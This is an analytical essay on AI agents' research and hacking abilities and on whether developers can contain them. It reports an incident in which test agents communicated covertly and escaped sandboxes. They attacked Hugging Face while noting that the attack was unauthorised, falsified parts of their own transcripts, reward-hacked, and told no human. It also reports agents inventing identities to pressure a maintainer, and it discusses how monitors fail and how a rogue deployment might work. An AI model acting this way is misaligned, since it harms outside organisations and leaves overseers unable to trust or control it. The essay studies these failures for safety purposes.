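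In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, accepts the safeguards but objects that no leading AI company gave legitimate investigators a verified way past them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved towards providing one. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users and urged other defenders to apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now covers the investigation of attacks, and aims to decide on applications for its basic level within two days.

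Approving an application in two days is quick, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only four days, so defenders would need approval before an emergency. Anthropic also warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work.

### Defending against biological weapons

Advocates expect similar benefits in biology. Pachocki names new therapies among the benefits of AI, and the faster science that King hopes for could help against an outbreak. An automated researcher might notice an unfamiliar disease in hospital records, design a vaccine against it and test existing medicines as treatments. Speed matters in an epidemic because each infected person can infect others.

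Biological defence can take much longer than attack. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and clinics. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days of those eleven months.

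Biological defenses are also less permanent than software fixes. Once a flaw is fixed, attackers can't use it against anyone who has installed the update, but a vaccine against one virus may give no protection against the next.

Supporters can reply that defenders should start early because defences take a long time to build. Better ventilation, stocks of protective masks and regular testing of sewage for viruses all help against many diseases. AI might also help to plan trials or improve manufacturing, which take more of the time, though Pachocki's essay does not estimate how much time AI would save. But governments could buy masks and improve ventilation without a stronger model. The biological argument therefore supports giving vaccine researchers good tools now more than training new models quickly.

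### Could the argument justify any pace?

Kahn's complaint that Pachocki's position is circular applies more widely. If a company trains a stronger model to protect people from its rivals' models, the rivals have the same reason to train stronger ones, and once they do, so does the first company. The need for defence therefore never gives any of them a reason to stop. Work on defence can even increase the need for it, as happened when a developer's own test models attacked Hugging Face.

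An argument for protection can easily become an argument for developing AI faster. In its launch announcement, for example, Anthropic calls the new hacking abilities another reason why the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". A government that feared falling behind could use the same words to defend developing AI at almost any pace.

Pachocki argues that confidence in safety should limit how fast companies scale up their models. He wants enforced standards, which would give the race a stopping point if they bound every competitor.

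Glasswing avoids part of the problem because Anthropic had already trained Mythos Preview before launching it. The project's partners could use their head start without anyone training a stronger model for them.

### Evidence that would favour early access

The most useful evidence would compare how long defenders take to install a patch for a flaw with how long another model takes to find that flaw. Early access works if defenders usually finish first. Anthropic reports that models are increasingly finding flaws that other models have already found, but its announcement does not give a rate.

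Researchers could also scan the same programs with each new generation of models. If early repairs were making software safer, later models should find fewer serious flaws in programs that defenders had already searched than in similar unsearched programs. Break-ins at organisations with and without early access would be harder to compare, because Anthropic chose many of its partners for their importance, and attackers may choose targets for the same reason.

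In biology, health authorities could rehearse their response to an invented outbreak, with and without AI, and measure the time from the first sample to a treatment ready for trials. To justify training stronger models quickly, supporters would also have to show that the newest models enable defences that the previous ones could not, and that defenders can put those defences in place before attackers obtain equally strong models.

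## The case that the dangers are overstated

Sceptics doubt that AI research systems are very capable or soon will be. They disagree on this both with people who want to slow the systems down and with people who want to give them to defenders. They point out that agents do best on short, clear tasks, which are also the ones companies like to demonstrate. A research project or a serious attack is a long series of tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and often nobody can say in advance what a good result would look like. If agents can't complete such a series alone, a wrongdoer still needs skilled helpers, who may object.

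### Errors add up over a long project

Doug Downey, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, told Heaven that an agent is less likely to get everything right when it has to chain tasks together. If an agent gets each step of a 20-step project right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the project, its chance of success is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

The usual reply is that agents can check their work and try again. If the agent notices every failure and retries once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and all 20 succeed about 95% of the time.

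This reply assumes that the agent always detects a failure and that its attempts are independent, so that failing once doesn't make it more likely to fail again. Neither assumption is safe. For example, an agent that has misunderstood a question will probably misunderstand it the second time too. The table shows how much the reply depends on these assumptions.

| After a failed step | Each step succeeds | All 20 steps succeed |
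|---|---|---|
| The agent never retries | 95% | 36% |
| It notices half of its failures and retries those once | 97.4% | 59% |
| It notices every failure, but the retry works only half the time | 97.5% | 60% |
| It notices every failure, and the retry is as good as a first attempt | 99.75% | 95% |

The length of the project matters less when the agent can retry. With 200 steps and both assumptions in place, it would almost never succeed without retries, but it would succeed about 61% of the time with one retry per step and about 98% of the time with two. Downey's argument is therefore strong where agents miss their own mistakes, keep repeating them, or get only one attempt at a step, as when a burglar sets off the alarm. It is weak elsewhere.

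### Agents try to answer two research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could complete a real research project. Their team, CRUX, found two AI papers whose authors had submitted them to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The authors wrote down the main question behind each paper, and agents tried to answer it. The authors, who had spent months on the same problems, then reviewed the results as they would any conference submission.

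One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured, and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike the data it was prepared for. Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for experiments, its own virtual computer and web access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

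Both papers were rejected. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 and called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the other paper 1 out of 6. The agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which Nguyen considered highly unscientific.

Kirgis and colleagues then read the agents' logs and identified five kinds of failure:

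- The agents misjudged what good research requires. They dropped promising ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial sets of data.
- They did not solve problems creatively. When AI reviewers criticised the design of an experiment, the agents added caveats to the paper and kept the design.
- They did not go back and start again. The agent working on tables ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, and did not change direction in the more than 100 hours it had left.
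- They managed time and money badly. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one declared its paper complete with seven hours to go, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it.
- They drifted away from their instructions. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

The agents did manage all of the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software running the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

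The logs also help test the reply to Downey. Checking worked on small steps, where helper agents misreported results five times and the main agent caught the mistake each time. On the project as a whole, each agent's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The agents therefore had good reason to think they were failing, but their next attempts were no better. Both also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the agents' own reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

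Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days, but it did find real data to work with.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the core team think that runaway superintelligence through imminent self-improvement is unlikely, and they acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. To guard against this, they recruited collaborators with other views, recorded twelve people's predictions beforehand, and released reviews and logs for others to check. The median prediction was a 30% chance that the agents would get a weak acceptance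 or better.

Bias is unlikely to explain scores as low as 1 and 2 out of 6. It is less clear how long the result will hold. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The study is also weaker evidence about danger than about research, because a criminal does not need an original idea or a referee's approval. An agent that can work for six days, get around technical obstacles and run its own experiments has many of the skills a criminal would want. If it also forgets explicit rules along the way, it is a worse researcher and harder to control.

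### How much agents do inside AI companies

The companies' own figures can make agents look almost independent or heavily reliant on people, depending on what they count. OpenAI's August 2026 figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures running time in eight-hour blocks, not how much useful work the agents did. An agent that spends eight hours pursuing a bad idea adds a full workday to the total, and one researcher can run several agents at once.

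The same report supports the sceptics on supervision. People had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Agents have been improving quickly, though. In October they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so some of the increase may not come from better models.

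These figures allow a rough check on Downey's argument. If a task twice as long were just two shorter tasks in a row, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the longer ones. The actual rate on the longer tasks is well above that, at 35%. Agents may be catching some of their own mistakes, or researchers may be choosing easier work when they hand over a long task.

Success also varies widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they watched training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote code for running finished models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes people as "central to AI development". Even so, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents.

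Google DeepMind gave sceptics some of their best evidence in October. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, and that people remained involved even where agents had taken over parts of the work. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

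The following month, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. A lab can have self-improvement in this sense while people still steer most of the work, so the two statements may be closer in meaning than they sound.

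The strongest evidence against the sceptics is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

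Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. However, METR was free to share its main conclusions and has no obvious reason to flatter the company.

METR's findings and the CRUX study can both be right. Researchers with good judgement can choose the direction, leave the engineering to agents and work twice as fast, even if the same agents would waste six days if left to work alone. Skilled attackers could divide the work in the same way, so agents' poor judgement is more reassuring about amateurs than about experts.

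### Agents do best where they can check the answer

In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The theorem means that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. The company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). This is evidence against the view that agents can't do original work over several days.

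Mathematics suits agents because a proof can be very hard to find but much easier to check. A program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language, and it certified this one. When a proof fails the check, the system loses only some computing time and can try again. The checker in effect satisfies the first assumption in the reply to Downey, that the agent notices every failure. Developers can also use it in training to reward a model automatically for each correct answer.

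Software comes close to this. An agent can run a program to see whether it crashes, and programmers can write tests for much of what it should do. Tests can miss errors, but they give the agent useful feedback within seconds.

Open-ended research has no such checker, and even experts disagree about what is good. Kirgis and colleagues cite NeurIPS experiments in which two committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. An agent can't learn reliably from such inconsistent verdicts. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and research funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

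In physical research, somebody also has to do the experiment. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. For that report, *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Ideas had become easier to produce, but testing had not kept up. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said that it had shrunk.

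Sceptics argue that the slowest part of the work will hold back the rest. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make this case in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They rely on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents did half of a project a hundred times faster and the other half took as long as before, the whole project would go only about twice as fast. They accept that progress will be quick on narrow tasks with clear measures of success, such as making existing AI systems more efficient, but do not expect this to lead to explosive progress.

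This argument is more reassuring about biological weapons than about hacking. Hacking resembles mathematics, because an agent usually finds out quickly whether it has broken into a server and can often try again. Work on a biological weapon, like other laboratory work, produces answers slowly, and failures use up materials. So agents could still be dangerous hackers even if the sceptics are right about open-ended research.

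### Two further claims

Sceptics also argue that the incidents so far are ordinary security failures. On this view, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems because of poor security engineering, and a properly built test environment would have contained them. If so, the incident is weak evidence of how good the agents are at hacking.

Skeptics also argue that making weapons takes practical skill, so even a complete and correct plan is of little use to someone without the tacit knowledge to carry it out.

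Neither claim depends on how well agents do research. Even if agents became excellent researchers, they could still be easy to contain, and a person could still fail to carry out a brilliant plan for a weapon. But the first claim applies only to hacking and the second only to biological weapons, so anyone who argues that the dangers are overstated in general needs both.

### What would change a sceptic's mind

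Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and newer models, including Fable 5. A result would be convincing if agents took questions from, say, twenty unpublished papers in several fields, worked without help, and wrote papers that referees accepted about as often as papers by people. The referees should not know which papers came from agents. The researchers would also have to report every attempt, because a company could otherwise submit hundreds of papers and announce only the few successes.

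Company figures could provide similar evidence. Sceptics should reconsider if agents began to finish most multi-day tasks without intervention, or if Google's 88% fell sharply while its research sped up. A fall without faster research would be weaker evidence, because a company can also reduce human involvement by checking less carefully.

Researchers will need to test new models soon after they come out. Experts can spend days reviewing an agent's paper, and by the time they finish, the developer may have replaced the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

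Doubts about the danger need different tests from doubts about the research ability. One test is whether an agent, given only a general goal by an unskilled person, can complete a whole attack on a realistic, well-defended test network. The equivalent for biology is a supervised trial, using harmless materials, of whether beginners with AI can do laboratory work that similar beginners without it cannot. The sceptical case would be stronger if several new generations of models failed these tests, especially if they had good tools, enough time and testers who were trying hard to make them succeed.

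## Whether developers can contain and watch an unattended agent

Sceptics who call the recent break-ins ordinary security failures are usually thinking of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant each of the agents it was testing to work alone and offline, and it had software to detect suspicious activity, but neither precaution stopped the attack. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that OpenAI has since published more about the failure than it had to.

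### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking the hacking test ExploitGym. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it switched off the safeguards that normally stop customers from using them for hacking. On 7 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents. Most of those that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never planned to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

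OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to its records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned one another jobs, set up mailboxes, and complained when one agent's work got in the way of another's. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help the others.

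On 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 joined the attack. By the time Hugging Face shut them out two days later, they had run their own programs on dozens of its servers and copied four private collections of source code.

The agents had worked out how to produce the test answers before they attacked anyone, although early reports described an attempt to steal those answers. They expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work as well and fail them for cheating, so most of them were trying to find out how the scorer worked when they broke into a company. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they did not need the information.

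### The signs OpenAI missed

Agents had been behaving like this for two months. The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training, against OpenAI's intentions | An internal team saw an agent doing both, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what the messages meant |
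| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym, and those on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared internal service until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, took it offline and later rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
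| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and shut the agents out |
| 13–19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

On 27 June, staff correctly identified which test had triggered the alert and could have ended that test. They may have seen little reason to, since a hacking test is bound to produce suspicious activity, and an agent attacking the wrong target can look much like an agent attacking the intended one.

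Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI recognised its own part only on 20 July, after the agents' activity in its systems set off an alert, and made this public on 21 July. OpenAI might have taken longer to find out if the agents had not been active in its systems.

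### Agents that recognised the attack as unauthorised

Wijk and colleagues found agents writing in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and found none that concluded it was an intended part of the test, so mistaking the company for part of the exercise does not explain the break-in. One agent wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged this limit but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

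Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. A few refused. When one agent suggested emailing a real researcher to ask for access to some data, another rejected the idea as manipulation, and the first agent dropped it. Training had evidently taught the agents some limits, but they applied them very unevenly, since they were willing to break into a company but not to email a researcher with a request.

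None of the agents told a person what was going on. An automated search of the transcripts, the records of each agent's reasoning and actions, found that between three and six agents considered doing so. Some of these thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. An easy way to contact staff might have helped in those few cases, but nearly all the agents never mentioned reporting.

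Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts. The changes they found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the automatic scorer, with little sign that the agents wanted to fool people. But people investigating the incident had to use the same transcripts. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

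### Why the agents behaved this way

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns in the agents' behaviour that contributed to the attack.

Training had rewarded shortcuts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and whatever it did before earning a reward becomes more likely in future. Undetected cheating can earn the same reward as honest work. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

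The agents also kept trying when a task looked impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those probably have no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board. Developers want automated researchers to persist, since hard research involves many failures, but an agent that has no acceptable way to give up may resort to methods its developer would not allow.

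OpenAI trains its models to share work with other agents through a tool made for that purpose. Unauthorised communication between agents probably grew out of this teamwork. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate, and rewards reinforced the behaviour. It often began when one agent left a note for itself and another agent found it.

Finally, agents took on one another's goals. One agent wanted to run a program on Hugging Face's systems, but paused because it recognised that it should not harm a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Employees face a similar problem when a colleague with no authority says a shortcut is fine, but they can usually ask a manager.

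OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. In a later test, it found that the instructions and software around its models in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers. The real number might be lower, because many agents joined only after others had found a way in, or higher, because a few persistent agents can recruit more.

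Most of this explanation is based on OpenAI's own analysis of its training. Both impossible tasks and goals picked up from other agents are also prominent in the outside review, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced the behaviour.

### What the outside review could not check

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

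The period they covered ended before the worst of the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to a group of computers that ran the company's test environments. OpenAI has described what happened and says it removed the footholds it knew of and rebuilt the affected systems, but no outsider has published a review of that week.

The investigators also had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents, because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", Semafor reports, after "slop", slang for careless AI-generated material. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to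 them, but are not confident that they would have noticed.

These limits affect some findings more than others. The investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, so the scale of the attack is fairly certain. They are less sure about the agents' motives. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the peak suggested that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, but the investigators did not have time to check those labels carefully. Before the review appeared, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stressed that METR had agreed to answer a specific set of questions, which is much less than a full investigation of the causes.

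### A loss of control or a badly built sandbox?

In a post that Platformer quotes, Cotra says she thinks the attack is "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* that "this might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". She believes that within six months agents will probably be able to set up what she calls a rogue deployment, in which AI systems run secretly inside the company that built them. Such agents could recruit newer models and weaken the software meant to detect them. If the company kept giving agents more of its work, they might end up controlling it, and governments might by then depend on its systems.

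Others in the field are also worried. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the agents cooperated in ways people find very hard, and much faster than people could. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no lab has a robust solution and that companies should act as if the attack had happened to them.

Many security engineers see the Hugging Face incident as a familiar kind of mistake. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI trained a model to find weaknesses, told it to be persistent and put it in an environment with weaknesses. The agents had separate sandboxes, but they all used one shared service that could reach the internet. He writes that engineers have struggled with sandboxes for over 30 years and now design them on the assumption that something will eventually get out. He adds that OpenAI's clean-up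 left behind material that another group of agents used to break in again. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends old precautions, such as isolating anything that runs code, and describes only the attacker's "speed and autonomy" as new.

Horatau's account explains well how the agents got out, since a sandbox with no shared services and no route to the internet would very probably have held them. The account explains less about what happened next. Hugging Face was running real defences on real systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in them. The poor design of OpenAI's sandbox does not make that part of the attack less skilful, or explain why agents that recognised an attack as unauthorised took part in it.

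Cotra's account depends more on what future agents will do. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, and nobody has reported evidence that any of them set up a lasting secret deployment. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Platformer also quotes, thinks they had the access and ability to set one up but doubts they did. "More than 50% of the way" is a judgement of how alarming the behaviour was, not a measurement. The remaining steps, such as deceiving a whole company for months, could be much harder than those the agents have taken.

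The engineers' remedy also works better for a test than for research. A company can isolate a hacking test because the test needs little from outside. An automated researcher has to read new papers, install software, use large data sets and share results with other agents. Each of these connections helps the research but also gives the agent a possible way out. If developers can contain agents only by cutting connections that research requires, they still have no way to contain a working automated researcher.

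### Incidents in other tests

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that an agent acted against real targets on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

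In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI as saying it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting".

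Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, switched off some safeguards and not told them to stay off the internet. The agents therefore did not escape from anything, and Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" for the same reason. AISI was unsure how far the agent in question believed it was still in a fictional exercise.

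*'Warning shots' for AI*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions that two other labs, Meta and Anthropic, made disclosures after OpenAI's. Anthropic reports four incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and the connection was live. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. After a first scan, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Like the outside review of the Hugging Face attack, that search relied on a company's AI to judge the behaviour of similar models. Anthropic has also agreed to an investigation by METR.

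Only the Hugging Face case shows agents defeating a sandbox that people had built and checked. In the other two cases, people had connected the agents to the internet, on purpose or by mistake. People will probably keep making such mistakes, so companies also need agents that behave well when a barrier is missing. Companies do not have such agents yet. In another AISI study, which Platformer mentions, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time.

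### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and stopped all work with the research model by 25 July. It also paused some aspects of training for two weeks, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause applied to reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them against attack and extend its monitoring.

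Agents that run untrusted code must now work in more isolated sandboxes, behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI designed these so that a single failure would not give an agent access to the internet or other internal systems. This largely answers Horatau's criticism, as long as the two layers do not share a weakness.

OpenAI has also changed its training. It is making wider use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for saying that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. New exercises teach agents to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. These measures address the causes OpenAI identified, but it has not yet shown how well they work on long tasks with thousands of agents.

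On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It applied its strictest security rules to all work with Astra and required monitoring whenever the model used tools. In mid-August, many Astra projects were still waiting to move to environments that met the new standard, with safety research projects due to move first. OpenAI imposed these restrictions before it was sure what Astra could do, whereas in June it had allowed the test to go on while it waited for clearer evidence.

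### Watching what agents do and think

OpenAI had monitored agents' written reasoning before July, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. Simple detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive AI investigators, which look at the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the agent unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

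That last rule, which makes uncertainty a reason to stop, could matter as much as the software. On 27 June, before the rule was in place, staff had an alert and the right explanation for it but let the test continue.

An hour is a quick response time for people, but agents can do a lot in that time. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder, which is about 290 an hour. An hour's delay would still have been short enough in July, because the agents took about half a day to get from first reading files on Hugging Face's servers to running programs there. Stopping faster agents would require automatic shutdown, which OpenAI says it is working towards for severe cases. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models being monitored, so a company under pressure from competitors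 has a reason to do less of it.

OpenAI believes that its current monitoring system would have flagged the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and hacking. However, OpenAI improved its monitors after it knew what the agents had done, so they may be worse at detecting a different attack, especially if future agents write less about their plans.

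Models' written reasoning is already becoming less reliable for monitoring, as OpenAI's evaluations indicated and AISI reported in December 2026. OpenAI's detectors of internal activity may help because they do not depend on what a model writes, but they would have to improve at least as fast as written reasoning becomes less useful. METR also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring in a review published in October 2026, and the company has since closed some of them.

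OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, because people could not keep up otherwise. But in July, agents readily helped other agents with projects they knew were unauthorised. An AI guard that did the same would be worse than having no guard. Before it relies on AI guards, the company needs evidence that they will report other agents even when those agents ask them for help.

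### What would settle the dispute

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reports. For the Hugging Face attack, investigators would need the training records and all records from 13 to 19 July. If training on impossible tasks and undetected cheating explains most of the behaviour, developers can change the training and see whether the behaviour stops. If similar behaviour appears in models with quite different training, Cotra's fears become more credible. Outside companies also need to know how much of the July attack depended on OpenAI's mistakes, because people who attack them with their own agents will not fix either problem for them.

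Outside testers could check the engineers' claim using a sandbox that the engineers consider well built. They could give the strongest available agents impossible tasks, plenty of time and the connections that real research needs, and put a harmless imitation of the internet outside the sandbox. If several generations of models failed to get out, the July incident would look much more like a design failure. If models kept getting out of sandboxes that experts had approved, better engineering would not be enough.

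Monitoring needs its own test. Testers could place a few agents instructed to misbehave quietly among thousands doing ordinary work, then measure how many the monitors caught, how quickly, and how often they mistakenly stopped one doing ordinary work. The results would matter most for agents that write down little of their reasoning. Companies would have to keep repeating the test, because a monitor that works on current models may fail on newer ones.

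Cotra's forecast, made at the end of August 2026, implies that leading agents will be able to set up a rogue deployment by the end of February 2027. Testers could check this in a copy of a company's research network with its usual defences and staff. A failed attempt would be evidence against her timing. If an agent succeeded, it would be hard to blame the result on one company's badly built sandbox.

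## Whether agents help attackers more than defenders

Nobody told the agents in the July incident to break into Hugging Face, but most cyberattacks have a person behind them, and many of those people now have agents too. Cheap, skilled computer work helps both thieves and the security staff who try to stop them, so the question is which side gains more.

### Cheap labour matters more than new tricks

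In a typical attack, the attackers choose a victim and look for a way in, such as an outdated program or an employee who will give away a password. Once inside, they work out how the network is arranged, gain access to more of it, and find and copy valuable files. Then they sell the files, pass them to a government or demand a ransom. Most of this work is routine reading, searching and trying things out, which an agent can do at any hour and against many victims at once.

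In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic sees more risk in attackers using AI to work faster and with fewer resources at every stage of an attack than in AI discovering flaws that nobody knew about. It accepts that such discoveries are also a danger, and public worry often centres on them.

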